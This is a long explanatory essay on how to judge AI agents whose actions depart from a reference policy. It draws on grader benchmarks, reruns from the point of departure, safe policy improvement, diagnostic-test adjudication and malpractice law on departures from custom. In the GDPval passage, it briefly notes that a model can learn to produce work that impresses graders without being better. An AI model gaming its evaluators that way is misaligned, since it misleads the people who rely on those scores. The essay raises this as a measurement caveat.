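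A constraint-based tutor accepts any mistake its constraints don't prohibit. An agent that does nothing satisfies both constraints, for example, so the list needs a third requiring that the passenger gets the seat they asked for. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, addresses this problem by storing one ideal solution to each exercise. Its constraints compare the student's query with this solution but allow for equivalent ways of writing each part. The tutor therefore depends on a reference again, and may reject an alternative that its constraints don't recognise as equivalent.

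In *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms*, Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal (2005) built both kinds of tutor for the same type of statistics problem. They concluded that model tracing took more work but could give more specific help, because the program could identify what the student was trying to do. Ohlsson and Antonija Mitrovic, who developed SQL-Tutor, disputed the fairness of the comparison. Specific help matters less when scoring an agent than in a classroom, and the choice depends more on whether it is worse to reject a good action or accept a bad one. If an unknown action could do serious damage, it makes sense to stop an agent whose step matches no rule. If the agent is working in a simulator and its developers want to find out what it can do, constraints are the better choice.

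Neither approach measures how good a correct solution is. A constraint-based tutor accepts any query that breaks no rule, whether elegant or clumsy, so ranking such queries requires a grader who can tell which is better.

### Whether graders can recognise better work

It's hard to test whether experts can recognise work that is better than their own, because their judgement is often the only standard available. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, provides some of the best evidence. Professionals in 44 occupations contributed tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that version with a model's, without knowing which was which.

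The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Unlike MYCIN's raters, these graders could prefer the model's work to the professional's, and they often did, so they clearly don't mark work down just because it differs from what a colleague would have done.

This doesn't show that the graders were right. Two graders given the same comparison agreed about 71% of the time, which is better than MYCIN's raters but still leaves a lot of disagreement. They also judged finished documents, without finding out whether the brief won the case or the care plan helped the patient. A document that looks better to a professional is usually better, but a model can also learn to produce work that impresses graders without being better.

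*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, separates the ability to describe good work from the ability to produce it. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote criteria that add points for what an answer should include and deduct points for what it should avoid. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The researchers also asked physicians to write answers. Without help, the physicians scored lower than the leading models. When given models' answers to start from, they improved on those from September 2024 models but, on average, could not improve on those from April 2025 models.

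So the physicians could set a standard that models met more fully than the physicians themselves did. Some of the gap may have the same cause as the experienced doctors' low checklist scores, since a physician who is used to giving short answers will miss items that a long answer covers. The criteria also limit what a model can gain, because an answer earns no credit for including something valuable that the physicians didn't think of, although it doesn't lose points for it either.

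### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are harder to grade, because even experts can't be sure which ideas will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

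Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences the researchers still felt strongly about after discussion. For the benchmark, they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

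Recordings of the discussions show why agreement was so low. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views about how much importance, novelty or practicality should count. Careful reading doesn't remove these last two kinds of disagreement, because they are about the world and about values.

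In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others scored within the range that chance could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

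The models clearly made some errors. Merely reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's estimated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

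The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, because *TASTE* is itself an agreement score. A model that spotted a fatal flaw in a popular proposal would be marked wrong on that pair. A reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and argued that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also leaves out the comparisons researchers were unsure about, where people barely agree with one another, so it can't show how models do on those.

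Other evidence on model judges is mixed. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, found strong agreement between a language model and several PhD-level AI researchers on 100 pairs, especially about how much each idea would contribute. But language models tend to favour their own output when judging. A judge with that bias would give good marks to departures that resemble its own habits, whether or not they were improvements.

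In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used experts to examine departures from the reference. They gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and scored more than 90,000 proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. Even a brilliant idea would score badly if nobody else had it, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. The models' proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst reviews. This suggests that most of those ideas were weak rather than overlooked, which supports using the match with later papers as a rough guide. But the reviewers were judging expected success, and experts are also likely to underrate an idea that their whole field has overlooked.

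Running the experiments avoids this circularity. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them decide which experiments to run, while a separate coding agent carried them out. The score depended on the results and the computation needed to reach them, so a model could beat the human experts by making choices they wouldn't have made. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best expert attempt to reach the same score, although the estimate of its advantage ranges from 1.15 to 4.37 times. *TASTE* couldn't have shown that a model was better than the people who set the standard, but it tests a different skill. It has models choose between proposals, whereas *TasteVal* has them design experiments on a fixed problem, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

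## Testing whether a departure was better

Evaluators can also experiment on a single disputed step. If the task runs in a simulator, they can return to the point where the agent's action differed from the reference policy's, try both actions many times and compare the results. If they can't rerun the task, they can use adjudication, in which a third party decides which action was right.

### Rerunning the task from the point of departure

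To compare the two actions fairly, the evaluator takes the agent's action in half of the reruns and the reference's action in the other half, then has a policy finish the task. If the reference finishes every rerun, the difference between the two average results is the difference between the two actions' advantages. This measure can undervalue an action that only the agent knows how to follow up. To compare the two approaches as a whole, the evaluator can let the agent finish after its own action and the reference finish after its own.

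Rerunning each action once gives little evidence about which is better. Suppose the reference's action leads to success 80% of the time and the agent's only 60%. If the evaluator tries each action once, both will succeed or both will fail 56% of the time. In more than a quarter of the remaining cases, the agent's action will succeed and the reference's will fail, so the worse action will look better.

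Small improvements take a lot of reruns to detect. An evaluator needs about 200 reruns of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 reruns of each.

The run that first drew attention to a departure shouldn't count towards its average. People often investigate a departure because it ended well, as they did with AlphaGo's move 37, so that result was bound to be good. Testing many departures also produces false discoveries. If 100 departures are all exactly as good as the reference's choices, about five will pass a test that wrongly declares an improvement 5% of the time.

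Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, reran language-model agents to find out when advice helps them. They took 1,864 recorded attempts at simulated app-use, household and shopping tasks. At every step except the last, they inserted a piece of advice and let the agent continue to the end. They did this with four kinds of advice, such as a critic's feedback or an action written by a stronger model, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

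Li and colleagues also rewound the agent to the same steps without giving it any advice. For one agent on the household tasks, a method that learned where to give advice raised the success rate from 52.5% to 78.4%, a gain of 25.9 percentage points. When they subtracted the effect of rewinding alone, 17.3 points remained, so about a third of the apparent gain came from giving the agent another try.

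When a failed attempt is rerun with a new action, the result can only stay the same or improve, so the action looks helpful even if it makes no difference. Rerunning successes makes the action look harmful, because those results can only stay the same or get worse. An evaluator who reruns the agent's action but compares it with a single recorded attempt by the reference can therefore overrate the action if that attempt failed, or underrate it if the attempt succeeded.

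Measured results can also contradict a judge's opinion of individual steps. In one test, advice helped less at steps a judge had marked as incorrect than at steps marked as correct. The first error the judge identified usually came late in the attempt, while advice helped most in the middle. Even a correct error label may therefore be a poor guide to where a different action would have changed the result.

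### Accepting a change only when the evidence is strong enough

Research on safe policy improvement offers a rule for deciding when to replace a reference policy. The new policy must perform better than the reference with high probability, as Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) explain in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. Safe policy improvement methods learn from records of past attempts, which is useful when trying an unproven policy could harm patients or customers.

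*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) divides the records into two sets, using one to find a promising policy and the other to test it, so that a policy can't pass just because it fits the records that produced it. The new policy hasn't been in use, so the test gives more weight to recorded attempts that the new policy would have been more likely than the reference to produce. If the reference took an action with probability 0.2 and the new policy would take it with probability 0.8, that step multiplies the attempt's weight by four.

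The test then calculates a cautious estimate of the new policy's average result. With plenty of data and a confidence level of 95%, one version is:

lower bound = estimated average − 1.64 × standard error

The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. Suppose the reference averages 0.70 and the new policy's estimate is 0.78. If the standard error is 0.06, the lower bound is about 0.68, so the developers keep the reference. If more data reduce the standard error to 0.03, the lower bound rises to about 0.73, so they can accept the new policy.

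Romain Laroche and colleagues apply similar caution to individual decisions in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). Their method copies the reference wherever the records contain too little evidence about an action. In one version, rarely tried actions keep the probability the reference gives them, and all the remaining probability goes to the best of the well-tested actions. For example, if an action needs at least 50 tries to count as well tested, the method would change a policy as follows:

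| Action | Times tried | Estimated result | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.60 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 300 | 0.70 | 30% | 99% |
| 3 | 190 | 0.65 | 19% | 0% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.90 | 1% | 1% |

Action 4 looks best, but its ten tries are below the method's cutoff. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the fixed cutoff with a limit on how far the policy can move, and the limit is tighter for actions with less evidence. Their version can take more risks on uncertain actions and still keep its guarantee.

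Sometimes nobody has written down the reference policy, for example because people made the decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimated it from the records. They proved that the guarantee still applies to the true policy, and their experiments showed little loss in performance.

None of these methods can justify an action that nobody has tried. If the airline's staff have never used the tool that swaps seats in a single call, the tool has no record of success and the reference gives it a probability of zero, so the method in the table would leave that probability at zero. Someone has to test the tool in a simulator or a supervised trial first.

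Failing the test also doesn't show that a departure is worse, because there may be too little evidence to tell. Keeping the reference policy is a sensible default when a mistake would be serious, but an evaluator scoring the agent should report such departures as undecided rather than as errors.

### Settling disputes with a third test

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new diagnostic test may be better than the accepted one. If the accepted test makes mistakes, a better test will seem wrong whenever it avoids them. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that identifies 98% of people who have a condition but would appear to identify only 67%.

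Discrepant analysis was an attempt to solve this problem. Researchers gave everyone both tests, gave a third test to those whose results differed, and corrected the accepted test's results where the third test contradicted them. Many used this method in the 1990s to evaluate new DNA-based tests for chlamydia.

Discrepant analysis is biased in favour of the new test. If both tests are wrong about a patient, their results agree, so nobody checks them with the third test. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, pointed out that the estimates are too high even if the third test is perfect. Miller (1998) also criticised the method, in *Bias in Discrepant Analysis: When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*.

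The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and the accepted test agree about 211 of 220 people and disagree about nine. A perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine. After researchers correct the disputed results, the new test seems to be right about 219 of the 220 people and to identify 45 of the 46 who have the condition, a sensitivity of 98%.

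Both tests missed the same six people with the condition and wrongly diagnosed the same person without it. The new test actually identified 44 of the 51 people with the condition, a sensitivity of 86%. The corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, so they never lower the rate of agreement. The FDA notes that tossing a coin instead of using a third test would also raise the rate of agreement.

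Hawkins and colleagues add that the corrected figures aren't always further from the truth than the original ones. Mistakes by the accepted test often make the new test look worse than it is, and the upward bias may partly offset this. But researchers can't tell how much error remains unless they know how often both tests were wrong.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that retesting only the cases on which two tests disagree is typically not recommended, but researchers still use versions of this method. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses and, in June 2024, retested only specimens on which the two had disagreed about flu, RSV or COVID-19. It then took the majority result of the three tests as the standard. A third test can't change the majority when the first two agree, so any mistake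 those two shared would remain.

### An example with 1,000 steps

Adjudicating only the cases where an agent and a reference policy disagree has the same effect on the agent's scores. Suppose they each choose an action in 1,000 situations, agreeing in 850 and differing in 150. Adjudicators find that the agent was right in 90 of the 150, the reference in 40, and neither in 20.

The agent's agreement score would be 85%. If every agreed step was right, the agent was right 940 times and the reference 890 times. If a check finds that 6% of the agreed steps, or 51, were wrong, both counts fall by 51.

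| | All agreed steps right | 6% of agreed steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy | 94.0% | 88.9% |
| Reference's accuracy | 89.0% | 83.9% |
| Gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Agent's reduction in errors compared with the reference | 45% | 31% |

The gap stays the same because an agreed step is either right for both policies or wrong for both. It depends only on the disputes, and equals (90 − 40) / 1,000. The evaluator therefore needs to settle only the disputes to find out which policy is more accurate. Without the audit, though, the evaluator can't know either policy's accuracy or the share of errors that the agent avoids.

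The FDA states the limit more strictly, advising that settling only the disputes can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. It is mainly concerned with sensitivity and specificity, which depend on how many people have the condition, including those about whom the tests agree. In its example, the disputes alone show that the new test was right about seven more people than the accepted test, but they don't show that both tests missed six people with the condition.

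An evaluator can check a random sample of the agreed steps instead of all of them. If a sample of 100 contains six errors, the true error rate among agreed steps is probably between 3% and 12%. That puts the agent's accuracy between about 84% and 91%, before allowing for adjudicator errors.

Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to combine such samples. In their invented example, a new test and an accepted test both classify 3,000 specimens, and a perfect third test checks 200 from each of the four possible combinations of results. The new test's sensitivity is 90% when compared with the accepted test, but the estimate from the samples is 95.6%. If the first two tests' results weren't used to choose the samples, an equally precise estimate would take about 1,450 uses of the perfect test instead of 800.

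### A fair umpire

These calculations assume that the third test is always right, but a person or model judging an agent seldom is. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, argue that the third test can be an imperfect "fair umpire", as long as it distinguishes people with the disease from those without it and doesn't favour either of the other two tests.

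The 1,000-step example shows why fairness matters. Excluding the 20 cases where both policies were wrong, the agent was right in 90 and the reference in 40. An umpire that judges correctly 65% of the time, whichever policy was right, would favour the agent in about 72 cases and the reference in about 58. The agent's margin is smaller than the true one, but it still comes out ahead.

Suppose another umpire is right 95% of the time when the reference is better but only 60% of the time when the agent is better. It would favour the agent in 56 cases and the reference in 74. It is right in 71% of cases, more often than the fair umpire, yet it picks the wrong overall winner. A language model that sees the reference's answer before it judges could have this bias.

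Glasziou and colleagues suggest judging a new test by what happens to patients afterwards. If it finds disease in patients whom the accepted test missed, researchers can check whether those patients later become ill or respond to treatment. Similarly, an evaluator could check whether people later had to reverse a coding agent's change. Such evidence is fair only if both choices had the same chance to succeed or fail. If reviewers examine the agent's code more closely than a colleague's, they will probably find more faults in it.

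This proposal focuses on cases where the tests disagree because it is meant to show which test to prefer. It doesn't conflict with the FDA's advice to check cases where the tests agree. Checking those cases matters when researchers also want to know how accurate each test is.

### Doctors and an AI system in urgent care

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, adjudicated disagreements between an AI and physicians in real medical care and also checked a sample of cases where they agreed. The study, in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, covered 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic, in June and July 2024. Before each visit, an AI system built by K Health asked the patient about 25 questions, read their medical record, and recommended a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals.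 A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decisions.

The AI and the physician agreed on everything in 262 visits, or 57%. Adjudicators reviewed all 199 other visits and a random 85 of the agreed ones. Each of those 85 counted about three times in the results, to represent the agreed visits they hadn't reviewed.

Four physicians with at least ten years' experience adjudicated the cases. For each case, two of them separately rated both sets of decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their ratings for either side differed by more than one level, a third joined them to discuss the case, though they didn't have to reach a consensus.

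| Rating | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's recommendations were rated higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%. The ratings were equal in the remaining 67.9%, which includes the 5% of visits where both sides were inadequate or both were potentially harmful. Scoring the AI by its agreement with the physician would have given it 57% and counted every difference as its mistake.

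The AI's lead came mostly from urinary symptoms, where it did better in 40.8% of visits and the physicians did better in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, the AI and the physicians did better equally often. Physicians' most common faults included leaving out tests, prescribing against guidelines and failing to refer patients for in-person care. They were better than the AI at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department and at noticing when a patient's account changed during the visit.

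The comparison was less fair than the sampling, because the adjudicators knew from the format which recommendations came from the AI, unlike the specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions in its final study. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, but Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic as a joint venture with K Health.

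The rating scale may also have favoured the AI. It defined "optimal" as an appropriate diagnosis and treatment that followed guidelines, and the AI's developers had built guideline-based rules into the system. The adjudicators considered each patient's circumstances, but a physician with a good reason to depart from a guideline still had to convince them of it through a transcript.

Other features of the study make the result hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers chose symptoms for which the AI had already proved accurate, and left out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its recommendations because its confidence was too low. Physicians could scroll down to see the AI's advice, but nobody knows how often they did. More than half of the disputed cases needed a third adjudicator.

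The researchers also had no information about what happened to the patients afterwards. The study is good evidence that many of the AI's departures were defensible and that experienced physicians often preferred them, but much weaker evidence that patients would have done better if their physicians had followed the AI's advice.

### Deaths and doses in sepsis treatment

To judge whether a departure was better, we need to know both what happened to patients and what would have happened under the other choice. A dispute over treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why this is difficult. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they often disagree about doses.

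In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to recommend doses every four hours, then compared its recommendations with the doses doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the model's recommendations and rose as the difference grew. Here the model was the reference policy, and the doctors departed from it. The result seemed to suggest that following the model would save lives.

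Critics rejected this inference because sicker patients get different treatment and are also more likely to die. Suppose 800 patients are mildly ill, get no vasopressors, and have a 10% death rate. Another 200 are severely ill, get high doses, and have a 40% death rate. A rule of never giving vasopressors would match the treatment of the first 800 and differ greatly from that of the other 200. The death rate would be four times as high where doctors departed from the rule, even if the drugs had saved many of those patients.

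Gottesman and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison earlier in 2018, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They showed that a similar pattern can appear for policies that give no treatment or choose doses at random. Comparing patients who are equally ill helps, but only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. For example, a doctor may give more of a drug because a patient looks worse than the recorded measurements suggest.

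Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the model's results by reweighting the records, much as Thomas and colleagues did. This uses the data better than comparing doses, but it too assumes that the records explain the doctors' choices. Also, when treatments are long, few records match the model's recommendations at every step. Three days of treatment in four-hour steps involve 18 decisions. If doctors make the recommended choice 60% of the time, independently at each step, they will make all 18 in about one case in 10,000, so 100,000 records would contain about ten complete examples of the recommended treatment.

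The model's doses may still have been good, but these objections mean the comparison couldn't show it. A trial could provide better evidence by randomly assigning patients to usual care or to care guided by the model, so that severity would be similar in both groups on average.

Developers can make the same mistake with an agent's logs. Runs that depart from the script may fail more often because the departures cause failures, or because the agent departs mainly when a task is already going wrong. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning the agent from the same point instead of estimating the effect from past decisions. Developers can do this in a simulator, but doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

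## How the law judges a professional who departs from custom

Courts have long had to decide whether a professional who did something unusual also did something wrong. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the conduct the law requires in the circumstances) and caused harm as a result. Applying that standard gives a pass-or-fail process score. It assesses the defendant's conduct, so a doctor can meet the standard even if the patient dies.

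Patients rarely sue a surgeon whose unorthodox operation succeeds, so most of the departures from custom in the law reports ended badly. Judges have still had to decide whether the departure was reasonable, which an agreement score does not measure.

### Custom as evidence

In most fields, following custom helps a defendant but doesn't decide the case. The leading American authority is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that lost two coal barges in a storm. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the only radios on board were the crews' own and weren't working. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios, so the owner had done what nearly all other tug companies did.

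The court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The Second Circuit held that some precautions matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Courts treat published technical standards similarly in fields from railways to medical devices and digital platforms. Complying with a standard almost never settles a case, and failing to comply rarely settles one by itself.

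### Custom in medicine

American doctors were under the same rule at the start of the twentieth century, but as their social status rose, courts let them set their own standard. The two usual reasons, according to Philip Peters in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024), are that lay jurors shouldn't be able to condemn a treatment most doctors use, and that doctors can be trusted to put patients ahead of profit when they decide what is normal.

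Some states still apply this rule strictly. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision stating that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Under this rule, a doctor who follows custom will almost certainly meet the legal standard, while one who departs from it has to explain why.

### When a departure counts as negligence

Scottish judges worked out a more forgiving rule for departures in *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), in which a hypodermic needle broke while a doctor was using it. A patient who alleges that a doctor was negligent in departing from normal practice has to prove three things:

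1. There was a usual and normal practice.
2. The doctor did not follow it.
3. No professional of ordinary skill would have done what the doctor did, if taking ordinary care.

An agreement score stops after the second step. In the seat-change example, all three agents departed from the normal procedure. A competent agent might well use a tool that swaps the seats in one call, so that agent passes the third step. No competent agent would cancel a booking without a request or leave the passenger without a seat, so the other two fail it.

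Lord President Clyde, who gave the leading opinion, thought that treating every departure as negligent would destroy the incentive for progress in medicine. The third step is therefore hard for the patient to prove. In *James McGraw against Greater Glasgow Health Board* (Clark, 2022), a man who had lost an eye alleged that a radiologist had misread his scans. Lord Clark explained that the test is not met if any ordinarily competent radiologist, taking ordinary care, would have done the same.

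The third step is harder to apply to a treatment that nobody else uses. The test is what a competent doctor would have done, so a new treatment can pass if experts accept that a careful colleague in the same position might have tried it. But those experts have to recognise the merits of something they have never done. Go professionals asked to judge AlphaGo's move 37 as soon as it appeared might have failed it.

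English courts reached a similar position in *Bolam* (1957). In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court (Hamblen and Burrows, 2023) summarises the test as whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. That body doesn't have to be a majority.

The House of Lords added a qualification in *Bolitho* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup when his condition worsened twice. A nurse called the senior registrar each time, but the registrar didn't come. Patrick recovered both times, but a third episode led to a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The registrar admitted that she should have attended but said she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway anyway, so the court had to decide whether that decision would have been negligent.

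Experts supported her decision, and she won. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson said a judge must be satisfied that such experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, a court can reject an expert opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis.

A judge took this approach in *Marriott* (1999), in which a GP left a man at home although his condition was getting worse after a head injury. The GP's experts considered this acceptable because a brain haemorrhage was very unlikely. The judge disagreed, because a haemorrhage would be disastrous and sending the man back to hospital would have guarded against it. An evaluator can check a reference policy in the same way. If the policy's usual choice risks serious harm to save a little effort, agreeing with it is a poor defence for an agent.

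### Two schools of thought

Doctors often disagree about which treatment is best. If each treatment has respectable support, a doctor isn't negligent for choosing one that the patient's expert witness would have rejected. American lawyers call this the "two schools of thought" doctrine.

*McCulloch*, for example, concerned Neil McCulloch, who died in 2012, aged 39, after fluid around his heart stopped it from filling properly. A cardiologist who saw him four days earlier had not suggested an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because McCulloch said he had no pain and the diagnosis was uncertain. One of the family's experts would have prescribed the drug even without pain, to reduce the inflammation and the fluid. The hospital's expert saw no clear benefit without pain, and noted McCulloch's history of stomach trouble.

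The trial judge found logical support for both opinions, so he could not hold the cardiologist negligent merely because he preferred one of them. The Supreme Court agreed, and applied the same test to which alternative treatments a doctor has to mention. Hamblen and Burrows give the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. If the doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion agrees, the doctor doesn't have to discuss the other six.

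The legal test gives full credit to the view of a responsible minority, while a script concordance test gives an unpopular answer only partial credit. But the legal test can't show which school of thought is right, so it would be a poor way to compare two competent agents.

Support from other professionals doesn't protect every decision. In *Montgomery* (2015), an obstetrician did not tell a woman with diabetes that a vaginal birth carried a 9–10% risk of a dangerous complication, because the doctor thought she would then ask for a caesarean section. The UK Supreme Court held that support from other doctors was no defence, because patients have a right to decide which risks to run. An agent booking travel may face a similar choice. Experts can say whether a cheaper flight with a tight connection is a reasonable option, but the traveller should decide whether to risk missing the connection.

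The doctrine protects only deliberate choices. In *Nestorowich v. Ricotta* (Ciparick, 2002), New York's highest court considered a surgeon who removed a nine-inch tumour and accidentally tied off the artery to the patient's only kidney. The trial judge had told the jury that a doctor isn't liable for an error of judgement that a reasonably prudent doctor could have made. The appeal judges said this instruction belongs only in cases where the doctor chose between acceptable treatments, and nobody suggested that tying off this artery was a choice. All but one still upheld the verdict for the surgeon because they thought the mistaken instruction had made no difference.

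A list of actions looks the same whether an agent skipped a step deliberately or forgot it, so to tell which happened, an evaluator needs some evidence of what the agent intended.

### The twins and the oxygen

The New York case *Toth v. Community Hospital at Glen Cove* (1968) concerned a doctor who may have known better than the custom. Stephanie and Jane Toth were born prematurely in June 1953 and were dangerously ill. Their paediatrician put them in an incubator and ordered oxygen at 6 litres a minute for the first 12 hours and 4 litres after that. The babies received oxygen for more than 30 days. Stephanie lost all useful vision in one eye, and Jane became completely blind.

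Doctors then believed that oxygen kept premature babies alive and prevented brain damage. A national study soon showed that oxygen caused retrolental fibroplasia, the eye disease that had injured the twins, and didn't reduce deaths. In June 1953, many doctors already thought oxygen was useless or not worth the risk, but many reputable hospitals still considered it necessary. The jury found that the paediatrician had followed acceptable practice, and the appeal court treated that finding as settled, even though the practice had turned out to be a tragic mistake.

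The family also argued that the nurses had never reduced the flow. In the month after the birth, the nurses recorded 6 litres ten times in their notes and never recorded 4. The paediatrician, who visited every day, said he had always found the meter at 4.

The doctor's lawyers argued that he could have ordered 6 litres of oxygen throughout without being negligent, because other hospitals were giving comparable amounts. They said he therefore couldn't be negligent for failing to notice that the babies were getting 6 litres. He would have passed a test that scored his agreement with those hospitals as the reference.

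Judge Keating, writing for the court, rejected this argument. A doctor must use "his best judgment and whatever superior knowledge, skill and intelligence he has", so following custom is not always a defence. The paediatrician knew that oxygen could damage the babies' eyes, and a jury could conclude that he had chosen the lower flow to reduce that danger. If he believed the precaution was necessary, he had to take reasonable care to see that it was carried out, even if other doctors would not have taken it.

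The hospital's nurses faced a different standard, under which any unauthorised departure from a doctor's written order was a fault. Keating considered it irrelevant whether 6 litres was acceptable elsewhere, because nurses have no authority to overrule a doctor's explicit order. A hospital can usually defend itself by showing that its staff followed orders, so it can't also claim that ignoring them was harmless because another doctor might have ordered something else.

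An eye specialist had also examined the twins but gave no advice on whether to continue the oxygen. He knew about the controversy too, but there was no evidence that he thought 4 litres was particularly dangerous. Custom therefore protected him, and the verdict in his favour stood.

The court ordered a new trial for the paediatrician and the hospital, so it did not decide that either had been negligent. A jury would still have had to find that the babies received 6 litres throughout, and that 4 litres would have prevented or reduced the injuries. The national study gave some support for the second point, because it found that raising the oxygen concentration from 35% to 50% for about 12 days at least doubled the rate of the disease in twins and other multiple births.

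*Toth* makes the standard stricter for a doctor who knows more than others, but it doesn't establish that better knowledge excuses a departure from custom. In *Nestorowich*, Ciparick wrote that doctors may be liable if their decisions don't reflect their own best judgement, or if those decisions fall below the accepted standard. So a doctor who is alone in believing that the accepted treatment is dangerous could in principle be at fault whether or not they give it.

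### From custom to competence

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called restatements. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Under the medical malpractice restatement that the institute's members approved at their 2024 annual meeting, a doctor must show the skill and knowledge that comparable practitioners, working in similar conditions, would consider competent.

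The new wording refers to what doctors consider competent rather than what they usually do. Under the old standard, a doctor could defend an obsolete treatment by showing that most colleagues still used it. Now a patient can reply with evidence that those colleagues regard it as inadequate.

Peters, who advised the drafters and supports the change, argues that the gap between the two can be wide. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict blood sugar control reduces complications of diabetes, only one patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Doctors can take up to a decade to adopt a new practice even when nobody disputes that it is better. Money influences custom too, since doctors who own a laboratory order more tests from it.

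The change is less abrupt than it looks. By 2000, about 40% of states had already adopted some form of a "reasonable physician" standard, and many judges elsewhere let experts testify about what was acceptable without asking what was usual. Early drafts of the restatement included a presumption that customary practice met the standard. The drafters removed it after objections, mainly from patients' lawyers, but the commentary still describes prevailing practice as usually competent. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

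The new standard gives juries more to decide, which raises the old worry that they can't judge medicine. The evidence Peters collects is fairly reassuring. Independent doctors reviewed the files of cases that had gone to trial. Patients had won only about half of the cases the reviewers thought they should win, and 10–20% of those the reviewers considered weak. The reviewers disagreed with one another in 25–30% of cases, so some apparent jury mistakes may be the reviewers' own. Jurors seem to side with the doctor when they are unsure, which is some comfort to a doctor who departed from custom for a good reason.

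### A tax on innovators

In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that courts discourage innovation by relying on custom, which "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators of conventional technologies". A doctor who chooses a new treatment over the standard one cannot cite custom as a defence if something goes wrong.

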